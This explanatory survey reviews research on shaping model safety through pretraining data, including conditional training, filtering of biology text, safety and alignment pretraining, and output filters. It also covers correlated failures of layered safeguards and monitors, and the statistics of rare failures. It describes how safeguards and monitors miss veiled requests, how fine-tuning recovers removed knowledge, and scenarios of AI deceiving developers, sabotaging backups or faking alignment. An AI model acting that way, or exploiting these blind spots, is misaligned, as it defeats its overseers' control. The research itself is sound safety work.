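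### Is conditional training safer than reinforcement learning?

Korbak, Bowman and Perez also argue that conditional training is less likely to cause serious alignment failures in more capable models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for exploiting the reward model's errors, whereas conditional training trains it only to imitate text that scores above a threshold, so it gains nothing by scoring higher. They compare this to quantilization, choosing at random from the best few percent of options instead of always taking the top one.

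By Bayes' rule, starting from the good tag multiplies a sentence's probability by π(good | s)/π(good), which is at most 1/π(good) because π(good | s) can't exceed 1. If 5% of sentences get the good tag, the limit is a factor of 20, however badly the scorer overrates the sentence. By contrast, at the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty weight of 1, an output that the reward model overrates by 10 points becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to a typical output. The limit is an advantage, but it weakens over longer texts. Five sentences in a row, each with its own good tag, could become up to 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times as likely. The limit also holds only if the model has learned the tags well.

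Another argument is that the model remains a predictor of web text, which makes its behaviour easier to reason about. Human writing reflects many conflicting preferences, but according to the authors it typically gives catastrophic outcomes a very low probability. They expect this to protect the model only while its prompts stay close to its training text. An AI agent operating a company's servers may be far from that text, and even a very low probability of catastrophe may be too high in a high-stakes setting.

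The paper also notes that pretraining text is fixed in advance, so a model can't influence its later training as it could in reinforcement learning, where it learns from its own outputs. It adds that predicting the next token is a simple, short-sighted objective, which might make a model less likely to develop long-term goals and hide them. This is speculative, and experiments on toxicity and code formatting can't test it. A drawback of fixed text is that training never corrects mistakes that appear only in the model's own outputs.

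Assistants would probably still need some reinforcement learning. Korbak, Bowman and Perez expect reinforcement learning to produce a useful assistant with less data than their method would need, but they hope that better pretraining would reduce how much reinforcement learning developers need. Any reinforcement learning after pretraining would bring back some of the risks that conditional training avoids.

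Readers of the post worried that a model that learns to avoid bad text by using a tag also learns how to produce it, and that an attacker or a software error could switch the tag. When the researchers had tested the bad tag, the models did tend to write toxic text after it. Developers could delete the tag from the model before release, but someone with access to the model's weights might be able to reconstruct it.

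Another concern was that developers would have to score the entire training text and pretrain again from scratch whenever they changed the scorer. In the later version of their paper, Korbak and colleagues reply that scoring takes little compute compared with pretraining because the scorer can be much smaller than the model. They add that Google's PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with tags on only a fraction of its pretraining text. A harder problem is that many important qualities, such as honesty, have no ready-made scorer. For these, the researchers would train a reward model, which can make mistakes, just as it can in RLHF. When readers asked whether the results would hold for models with billions of parameters, the researchers were not sure.

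## What have later changes to pretraining data shown?

Researchers have since changed the pretraining data of models with 1.7 to 6.9 billion parameters, about 14 to 56 times the size of the 2023 models. The changes had large effects on average behaviour, and several remained after fine-tuning. But the tests used hundreds or thousands of questions and mostly measured failure rates of several percent or more, so they provide little evidence about failures that occur once in a million outputs.

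Developers can change the data in three ways. Removing harmful text stops the model from learning a dangerous capability. Rewriting or tagging the text lets the model learn about a harmful subject together with reasons to avoid the harm. Adding text in which AI systems behave well changes the model's predictions of how an AI system will act.

### Removing text about dangerous biology

Fine-tuning can teach a model not to reveal a dangerous fact, but the fact usually stays in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can recover it by fine-tuning the model again. This is a serious problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because users can also switch off any output filter. If the developer removes documents that state the fact from the pretraining data, there is much less to recover.

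In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology, then removed every pretraining document containing at least two of them. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase with higher-quality text. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase and kept the harmless ones, so only about 5% of that phase's documents were removed. The classifier needed less than 1% of the compute used for training.

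The test questions came from WMDP-Bio, a benchmark on biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Many of its questions are easy to game. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, although blind guessing scores only 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two cleaner sets:

- On 1,076 questions, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance.
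- On 868 ordinary multiple-choice questions, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one. They still did better than models treated with circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

Filtering's main advantage appeared when researchers tried to teach the models the removed material. They fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text on those subjects, over 10,000 steps, and the filtered models resisted relearning it better than any others. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give filtered models the knowledge they had never learned.

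O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training data. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its data and questions, and collecting truly dangerous data might require rarer expertise. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training text, but this did not clearly help and often raised the filtered models' scores.

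In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. A "medium" sized model's score on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). They do not give the number of questions. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on general knowledge, code or prose. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so the result is weak evidence about models with much more of this knowledge. Chen and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning could restore what was lost.

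They also found that a classifier's good test score can be misleading. Their most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a large model given written instructions. When they used it as a second check on real pretraining text, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect the cause was a distribution shift between the artificial documents and real ones.

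All these scores measure average knowledge, so a model that scores at chance on 1,076 questions might still have learned a few dangerous facts. Removing knowledge does have an advantage over fine-tuning that these averages don't capture. Fine-tuning makes a model less likely to output a fact, but an attacker can compensate by trying more prompts. If the model never learned the fact, even a million prompts will produce only guesses, so the worst prompt should still have a low elicitation probability. This helps only with failures that require rare knowledge, and not with failures such as threatening a user or deleting a company's records.

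### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The models trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

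O'Brien and colleagues reply that if people can find the text with a search tool, they can also read it themselves, so the model gives them little extra help. They add that a company that keeps its weights private could benefit from this weakness by giving trusted biologists a model connected to a database of sensitive papers and withholding the database from everyone else.

The point about search is convincing when a single abstract contains the answer. It is less convincing when a capable AI agent can find dozens of papers, combine them and explain why an experiment failed, because a beginner with the same papers could not do this alone. With such an agent, removing text from the pretraining data protects only to the extent that the missing knowledge is hard to find elsewhere.

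It may also be impossible to remove some skills without losing useful ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of hacking, which is closely tied to the skills needed to defend computers. It also lists as an open question whether models can develop dangerous capabilities from text that every filter would accept as harmless.

### Rewriting and tagging harmful text

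Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, kept most harmful subjects in the training data but changed how the text presented them. Their model had 1.7 billion parameters. They scored 600 billion tokens of text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and made four changes:

- A language model rewrote harmful text with an explanation of the harm, producing about 100 billion tokens. For example, a web page about postcards of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
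- The worst text became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses.
- The refusals then became educational articles about why such requests are wrong.
- In harmful passages, the researchers inserted a warning tag at random places, equal to 5% of the passage's length.

Unlike the good and bad tags of conditional training, the warning tag is used to choose between several candidate continuations while generating text. For each candidate, the software calculates how likely the model is to produce the tag next. It drops the half with the highest probabilities and continues with the most likely remaining candidate. Because this rule only compares candidates with each other, it still accepts some when all are harmful, which Redwood's filter does not.

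The researchers tested the models with harmful requests at three stages. Straight after pretraining, 44% of attacks succeeded against a standard model and 11% against the safety-pretrained one. Ordinary fine-tuning with examples of refusals then brought the rate close to zero for both. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The rate rose to 38.8% for the standard model but was 8.4% for the model with the full set of changes.

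Maini and colleagues also added the changes one at a time and measured each result after the mathematics training:

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Original text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Refusals as well | 25.1% |
| Moral education as well | 20.0% |
| Warning tags as well | About 8% |

The requests came from four public benchmarks, and such benchmarks usually contain a few hundred requests at most. That is enough to tell 39% from 8%, but a score near zero could mean a failure rate of one in a thousand or one in a million. Two models that looked equally safe after fine-tuning differed greatly once they were trained on mathematics, so a score near zero guarantees little.

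Timing seemed to matter too. When Maini and colleagues introduced the warning tag only during fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded after the mathematics training. This fits the 2023 suggestion that early feedback lasts longer, but the gap between 30% and 8% probably overstates the effect. The 8% appears to include the benefit of the rewritten text and refusals, and the model with earlier feedback also got more of it, as in the 2023 experiments.

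The changes caused little loss of general ability. The safety-pretrained model did about as well as the standard one on nine common tests. It was at least as helpful on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, although unnecessary refusals rose modestly, according to the paper's introduction. In a related 600-billion-token experiment, Sam and colleagues saw no obvious loss of ability from introducing such changes earlier.

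### Does a model need to see bad text?

Maini and colleagues found that training only on the safest text made their model easier to attack. Their explanation is that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. If they are right, a developer who removes all hateful writing might produce a model that continues hateful messages because it doesn't recognise them as hateful.

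The evidence is only suggestive. The difference was just five percentage points, and a model trained on the safest text also missed a lot of ordinary information about history, crime and politics. Its weaker understanding of these subjects may have mattered more than its lack of training on harmful text.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that removing text worked so well for biology because it targeted knowledge rather than propensities, meaning a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. A model can be toxic or go along with a harmful request without any precise knowledge, so removing a small set of documents wouldn't prevent this behavior. Seeing examples of the behavior may instead help the model avoid it.

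To check this, they ran their own attacks on Maini's models. The filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and prompts with many examples of bad behaviour still worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. This distinction is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because the two lines of research used different models, data and tests, and nobody has yet compared removing facts with removing bad behaviour in one experiment.

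Many high-stakes failures involve both knowledge and a tendency to misuse it. For example, an AI agent that sabotages a company's backups uses technical knowledge that it also needs for its work. Removing that knowledge would make the agent useless, so developers would have to change the tendency.

### Adding examples of good AI behaviour

Pretraining data contains many texts about AI systems, including science fiction and research papers on how AI might deceive people. When a prompt describes the model as an AI assistant, the model may imitate the systems in those texts. Adding documents in which AI systems behave well should make good behaviour a more likely continuation.

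Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

For 2,671 of the questions, several language models wrote news articles, research papers, stories and other documents about AI systems in similar situations. On average, each question had about 2,800 documents in which the AI chose well and explained why it had avoided the alternative. These made up about 1% of the training text. For comparison, the researchers also trained models with documents in which the AI chose badly. They trained another after removing most text about AI, about 9% of the original documents.

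All the models then received the same fine-tuning, with 2.15 million conversations and about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the share of bad choices on the 2,671 questions, averaged over eight ways of presenting each one. In the last column, the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless:

| Change to the pretraining data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with the extra instruction |
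|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad behaviour added at the very end | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good behaviour added at the very end | 0.9% | 15% | 9% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing text about AI, and most of the benefit survived fine-tuning. Adding them only in the last billion tokens of pretraining, half of which were new documents, worked almost as well as adding ten times as many throughout. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing model instead of training a new one. When Tice and colleagues continued training on about 730 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, the share of bad choices stayed roughly the same.

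The results for bad examples are harder to explain. When they were spread throughout pretraining, the fine-tuned model made fewer bad choices than one pretrained on the unchanged data, perhaps because it is easier to train a model out of bad behaviour it can recognise. Adding them at the very end of pretraining made the model worse both before and after fine-tuning.

#### Why the 9% needs care

With two options, random answers would be bad half the time. The unchanged model's 45% is close to that, so it doesn't show a strong tendency to misbehave. The added documents may mainly have taught the model which answer to choose. Tice and colleagues held back 1,503 questions to check whether it had just learned the answers to the test. Before fine-tuning, bad choices on these questions fell from 40% to 6%, so the effect extended to new questions. But the same language model generated both sets of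 questions, and they covered similar dangers.

The effect was weaker when the documents were less like the test. Stories in which a kind AI companion joins the cast of a classic novel helped much less than documents about high-stakes choices. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that similarity to the test may be the main reason for their best results. This matters for rare failures, which often happen in situations that nobody thought to write about.

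Even the best rate after fine-tuning, 9%, amounts to about 240 of the 2,671 questions, so the experiment measures average behavior. One row of the table suggests that very low rates may also be fragile. The model trained on good examples at the very end chose badly only 0.9% of the time, or on about 24 questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, that rose to 15%, or about 400 questions. The model was still far safer than the unchanged one, but it had lost its advantage over the model trained on good examples throughout. If small failure rates rise this easily, developers have to measure them again after every later stage of training.

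Tice and colleagues blame this rise on a mismatch in the training data. The safety examples in fine-tuning covered toxic text and dangerous requests from users, while the test covered deception and the pursuit of power. The mismatch also makes the comparison unfair to fine-tuning, since examples closer to the test might have achieved more. Two other open models of similar size, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, were not trained on the new documents. With the extra instruction, they made bad choices on 8% and 13% of the questions. Differences in the rest of their training could explain this, but the results show that developers can reach similar rates without those documents.

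The average score on seven general tests fell modestly, from 49% to 45% when the researchers added good examples throughout and to 47% when they added them late. Some individual scores fell more, such as the score on an easy science test, which dropped from 85% to 74% when examples were added throughout. Tice and colleagues think better mixtures of data could avoid most of these losses. They trained only one model of each kind, at about $35,000 each, so they can't tell how much of the difference was chance.

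The documents also leave unclear why an AI system behaves well. An AI that obeys its developers in a story might be trustworthy, or it might be waiting for a better chance to betray them. Writers could reduce the ambiguity by describing systems that pass up many chances to get away with misbehaving over many years. It is unknown whether a model would learn the difference, and multiple-choice questions would be unlikely to show it. Tice and colleagues also found that good examples did not protect models from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

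### Will the effects last in frontier models?

Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are much larger than any of these and go through much more training after pretraining. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or training for long chains of reasoning, both now common. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes conflicting results from other recent studies that added documents near the end of pretraining. In one 2026 study, documents about an AI's principles improved its behaviour as an agent, and the effects could persist through reinforcement learning. In another, the effects tended to disappear during reasoning training, and the documents brought no clear improvement in realistic conversations or agent tasks.

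Changes to pretraining data may have stronger effects in larger models. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that the influence of pretraining grows with model size and the amount of data. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, also predicts substantially larger effects in frontier models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing dangerous knowledge became more effective as models grew.

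The same paper warns that this trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses, or from a few more in its prompt. The number of missed examples also grows with the size of the training set. Suppose one token in 10,000 is dangerous and a filter misses 1% of dangerous tokens. A training set of 550 billion tokens would still contain 550,000 dangerous tokens, and one of 20 trillion would contain 20 million. The paper calls for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

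Removing text may also become harder to justify. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that developers with enough compute get the best general performance by keeping all their text, even text that looks like junk. The paper studied filtering for quality rather than safety, and a safety filter removes a much more specific part of the data. But large developers are short of new text, and they may become less willing to give up 8% of it.

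Developers could settle some of this, since several have said they remove harmful text from their pretraining data. But their published descriptions often leave out how much they removed, so outside researchers can't yet compare results at frontier scale with those from smaller models.

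## Should the model or the filter be made reliable?

Redwood's filter cut the share of story completions containing an injury from 2.4% to 0.003%, or about 800-fold, while conditional training cut an average toxicity score about 13-fold. We can't tell from these figures which approach works better, because Redwood counted injuries that people had labelled, whereas Korbak and colleagues averaged the scores of an automatic classifier that had also tagged the training text.

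An average score also makes it hard to tell how large an improvement is. The fall from 0.0141 to 0.0011 is 13-fold if harmless text scores zero. If harmless text scores 0.0005 on average, the part of the score due to harmful text fell about 23-fold, and if it scores 0.001, about 130-fold. Redwood's figure is uncertain too, since the reduction would be about 350-fold at the upper end of the 95% interval for its baseline classifier.

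A filter could beat conditional training on the toxicity test without making outputs safer. Suppose a developer took an ordinary model and rejected every sample that the toxicity classifier scored above 0.00056, the threshold for the good tag. The accepted samples would average at most 0.00056, half the score of conditional training, even if they included many threats that the classifier missed. A fair comparison therefore needs a judge that wasn't used to train either system.

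### An experiment that could compare them

Redwood's injury task would be a reasonable choice. Researchers could pretrain two generators of the same size on the same stories, one in the ordinary way and one with tags that mark injuries, and test each with and without a filter. The results for all four systems would show how much the two approaches overlap. If feedback during pretraining cuts failures tenfold without a filter but only twofold with one, the filter would have caught most of the failures that the feedback removes.

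People who had not labelled the training data would judge all the outputs by the same written definition of an injury. Making either method stricter reduces quality, so the researchers would have to compare systems whose stories readers like equally well. They would also have to give each system the same total compute, including what it would use to produce outputs over its expected lifetime.

Redwood's contractors could write the completion themselves, which tests a filter but not a generator. In a fair comparison of the two, they would write only the prompt and would succeed only if the whole system produced a completion describing an injury. The same attackers would work on each system, with the same tools and for the same number of hours.

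### Training costs and running costs

Feedback during pretraining adds computation only once, and the proportion it adds depends on how large the scorer is compared with the language model. In the 2023 toxicity experiment, each had about 124 million parameters. Training on a text takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it once, so scoring would have added about a third to the computation used for training. With the same scorer and a language model 100 times larger, it would add about 0.3%.

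A filter adds compute to every output. Redwood's classifier had 11% as many parameters as its generator, and each accepted sentence took 2 to 2.5 draws, so filtered sentences needed very roughly 2.2 to 2.8 times as much compute as unfiltered ones. Anthropic's latest published design adds only about 1%, but it stops a bad reply instead of drawing another. Correcting a filter takes much less compute than correcting the model, because if people discover a new kind of failure, the developer can retrain a small classifier instead of repeating the pretraining.

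### No filter, or no acceptable output

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without its filter, which returns the failure rate to the generator's base rate. For Redwood's system, failures would rise from about 3 per 100,000 outputs to 2,400. Changes to pretraining stay in the weights, so they matter most for openly released models, although users can still fine-tune the model or switch a conditional tag from good to bad.

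A filter has the advantage that it can block every output. Redwood's systems found no acceptable sentence for 3 to 13 of 5,000 prompts, depending on the classifier, and output nothing. A missing sentence is harmless, but an AI system controlling a hospital ventilator could kill someone by doing nothing. Its developers would need to choose a safe default action in advance.

Resampling is most dangerous when a prompt has few harmless completions. Suppose 99.9% of a prompt's completions are injurious, and the filter accepts 0.082% of injurious completions and 75% of harmless ones, which are about the rates of Redwood's baseline classifier. Then about 0.082% of all draws are injurious completions that pass the filter (0.999 × 0.082%), and 0.075% are harmless completions that pass (0.001 × 75%). An accepted completion is therefore more likely to be injurious than harmless, even though the filter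 rejects all but about one in 1,200 injurious completions.

Redwood Research described this problem in 2021, early in the project. If a filter rejects 99 completions and accepts the hundredth, it is unusually likely to be wrong about the last one. The filter could compensate by becoming stricter as rejections accumulate, but this would leave more prompts without an output.

### Judging an action before its effects are known

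A filter for an AI agent has to judge each action before the agent takes it. A reader can usually tell from a story whether somebody gets hurt, but the effect of deleting a folder depends on whether another copy exists. Redwood's setting assumes that overseers can safely evaluate any new example during training. To evaluate an agent's actions safely, overseers might have to run each command on a simulated server, which may differ from the real one in a way that changes the command's effect.

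Pretraining could have a small advantage here because a scorer can use later text to judge earlier text. If a forum post describes a command and the next paragraph describes the data it destroyed, the scorer can tag the command as bad. The 2023 toxicity experiment scored each sentence separately, so it did not use later text in this way.

### Is a reliable generator only a matter of efficiency?

Redwood Research planned to make the filter reliable first. The team would attach a classifier to the generator, make the combination safe, and then train a single generator to behave the same way, probably by reinforcement learning with the classifier as the reward model. The main benefit of this second step would be speed, because the system would no longer have to draw and check several completions. The team also expected progress on it to be much easier to measure, since checking an output with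 a classifier takes far fewer resources than asking a person. Ziegler and colleagues left the second step out of their paper because they were studying reliability rather than efficiency.

This reasoning is correct in the ideal case. A perfectly trained generator would produce each output with the same probability as the filtered system, so it would have the same failure rate, b × m / A. Adding the filter again would not lower that rate, because the filter would accept every remaining failure.

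Reinforcement learning would probably fall short of this ideal. If rejected outputs score 5 points below accepted ones and the KL penalty has a weight of 1, training cuts the odds of a rejected output only about 150-fold, even at the optimum. With the figures for Redwood's baseline classifier, the new generator would produce an injury in about 0.025% of outputs, nine times the rate of the filtered system. The filter would recognise most of these injuries, so the developer would have good reason to keep the filter running.

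The plan also depends on a generator that rarely fails. If a model tried to cause harm in every output, every output that got past the filter would be a failure, however good the filter was.

By late 2022 Redwood had doubts about its results, and dmz thought a fine-tuned generator would have been a better final product for the experiment than a filter. A filter has to recognise every version of a harmful act, including versions that a more capable model has disguised, but this is unnecessary if the model never attempts the act.

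Korbak and colleagues also argue for changing the model. They cite Redwood's paper as part of their evidence that even the most effective filters "fail to catch a large amount of undesirable content". That description is harsh for the performance of Redwood's filter on ordinary stories, but fair for its performance against deliberate attacks.

If developers rely on the model alone, they can't easily tell whether it has stopped attempting a harmful act or attempts it too rarely to show up in tests. A filter can provide a warning. Suppose a model attempts the act once in 10,000 outputs and the filter catches 99.9% of attempts. A million outputs would then contain, on average, about 100 blocked attempts and 0.1 successful ones, so developers would probably learn of the problem before it did any damage. But someone would have to review the alarms, and most of them might be false.

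### When both layers have the same blind spot

Developers don't have to choose, and Korbak and colleagues proposed their method partly as a complement to filtering. Suppose that a model fails once in 1,000 outputs after ordinary pretraining, that feedback during pretraining cuts this tenfold, and that a filter misses one in 1,000 of the ordinary model's failures. If the filter rejects few harmless outputs, A is close to 1 and the combined failure rate is simply b × m:

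| Case | Failure rate before filtering | Share of failures the filter misses | Failure rate after filtering | Failures in a billion outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| Both, with independent errors | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| Both, but feedback removes only failures the filter would catch | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
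| Both, but half of the remaining failures pass the filter | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 50,000 |

Feedback during pretraining and the output filter could easily miss the same failures if one classifier both tags the pretraining text and filters the outputs. Korbak and colleagues mention adversarial training as a way to improve the scorer, so a developer might use the resulting classifier for both jobs. Of the ordinary model's 1,000 failures per million outputs, the classifier recognises all but one. If feedback removes 900 of the 999 recognised failures and leaves the missed one, the filter still lets through one failure per million outputs. The feedback has then made the model safer to run without a filter, but the filtered system fails as often as before.

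A failure rate of 1 in 20,000 would be worse than using the filter alone, and would mean that the failures the filter misses had become 50 times as common. This could happen if the classifier tags those failures as good. A 50-fold rise exceeds the 20-fold limit for a single sentence in the toxicity experiment, so it would require a rarer good tag, an output with several tagged sentences, or reinforcement learning against the same classifier.

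Developers could miss this problem if they tested the filter only on failures from the old model. They would expect one failure in 10 million outputs and be wrong by a factor of 500. To avoid this, they would have to measure the filter's false negative rate again on the new model's failures, which are harder to collect because the new model fails less often.

### How often safeguards fail together

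Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for two safeguards that check the same input. If their separate probabilities of failure are p₁ and p₂, the probability that both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each safeguard misses one harmful input in 1,000. If ρ is 0, both miss one in a million. If ρ is 0.01, they miss about 11 in a million, and if ρ is 0.1, about 101. The second safeguard still helps in every case, but even a weak correlation removes most of the expected benefit when the miss rates are this low.

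Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards on two open-weight models. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, attacks got through the full stack more often than the safeguards' separate results predicted. The stack also wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. Much of the correlation between the safeguards' failures came from the harmful requests, because some were more likely than others to get past any safeguard. The experiment could not show that particular kinds of safeguard share weaknesses.

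A model and its filter can also make the same mistakes. For *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote 647 harmful requests in three ways, from blunt to indirect. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight attempts. All seven monitors Karne tested missed more of the indirect versions than the blunt ones, and they were worst at catching the requests the model answered.

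One monitor, Qwen3Guard, flagged 40% of the indirect requests but only 26% of those that the model answered. If its mistakes had been independent of the model's, it would have missed about 204 of the 340 answered requests, but it missed about 250. The increase was only about a quarter because the monitor missed 60% of the indirect requests overall, and a rate that high can't even double, while a miss rate of one in 1,000 could rise several hundredfold.

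Adding more monitors did not solve the problem. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than would be expected if their errors were independent. With false alarms fixed at 1% of harmless requests, Karne also compared monitors on the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one. The best single monitor missed 153 of these, but all seven together missed 184, because each needed a stricter threshold to keep the combined false alarm rate at 1%. Monitors that read the model's internal activity were more prone than most of the text classifiers to miss the same requests as the model. Cunningham and colleagues had better results from combining a probe with a classifier, so the benefit of combining monitors seems to depend on which ones are paired and which attacks they face.

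Karne traces the shared mistakes to wording, which both the model and the monitors treat as a sign of harm. These monitors check only the request. A filter that checks the reply might do better, because the answer to a veiled question can be openly harmful. After retraining on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, Qwen3Guard caught 89% of the harmful requests that the model answered, up from 24%.

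Buying a filter from another company may not make its errors independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites research in which two models from different vendors usually gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It also cites work which found that models with more errors in common were worse at overseeing one another. The problem is older than language models, as Knight and Leveson found that errors in separately written versions of the same program were not independent either.

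In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine whether training methods fail in the same cases. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures coincide perfectly. Dung and Mai compare seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model that only pretends to be aligned. They conclude that RLHF and two other methods that fit easily into current training share almost all of their weaknesses. Their analysis rests on judgement rather than experiments. It leaves out monitoring, which they consider a promising extra layer because it works so differently from training.

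Nobody appears to have combined feedback during pretraining with an output filter and counted the failures that get past both. The closest experiment is by O'Brien and colleagues, who combined data filtering with circuit breaking and found that each method covered a weakness of the other. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using dangerous text in a prompt and made them more resistant to attacks on their internal activity. The combination still failed when an attacker used fine-tuning and prompts together.

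## How many clean tests show that failures are rare?

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million outputs, a developer needs about 3 million test outputs with no failures. This figure applies when the tests are independent and resemble real use, and the judge catches every failure. Real tests rarely meet these conditions, which can sharply increase the number needed.

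### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is F and a developer runs n independent tests, all of them pass with probability (1 − F)^n. The 95% upper bound on F is the value at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − F)^n = 0.05.

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A system with a failure rate above F would fail at least once in more than 95% of sets of n tests. For large n, F is very close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 99.9% it becomes 6.9. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% therefore takes about 2.3 times as many tests for the same bound, while lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many.

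A good system can easily fail such a test. A system with a true failure rate of one in ten million, ten times better than the target, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million tests. To have a 95% chance of no failures, it would need a true rate of about one in 58 million.

People have to judge the outputs, and this is expensive. Redwood Research put the cost at about $10,000 for 30,000 labels, or 33 cents each. At that price, the rule of three gives:

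| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Cost of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion | $100 billion |

The last row shows the failure rate that keeps the chance of any failure below 1% over a day of a billion queries. To support that claim for one day, a developer would have to test 300 days' worth of traffic. The result would apply only to the version tested. A developer who retrains the model every month and wants to rule out a failure rate of one in a million for each version would spend $12 million a year on labels.

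### What aircraft engineers concluded

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. The most critical aircraft software may be required to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour flights. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated that a test of one copy of such a system would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

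They also considered whether engineers could fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, removing six bugs cut the probability of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Developers who repeatedly attack and retrain a model face the same difficulty, because each repair makes the next failure harder to find.

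Test outputs can be collected faster from language models than from flight-control software. A flight-control program has to process its inputs in real time, whereas a language model service that answers a billion queries a day produces 3 billion outputs in three days. Judging those outputs is the slow part. Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it, and this is especially true when a person has to read the text.

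Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with beliefs held before the test. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours is only 50%. For a language model, the equivalent rule is

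P(next m outputs all pass | n clean tests) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

if every failure rate between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start. After 3 million clean tests, the chance of a billion more outputs without a failure would be about 0.3%.

### When a few tests fail

A test with k failures in n outputs has an exact 95% interval. Its upper end is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more would have a 2.5% chance. For rare failures, the interval is a range for the expected number of failures divided by n:

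| Failures observed | 95% interval for the expected number | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 6.3 million |
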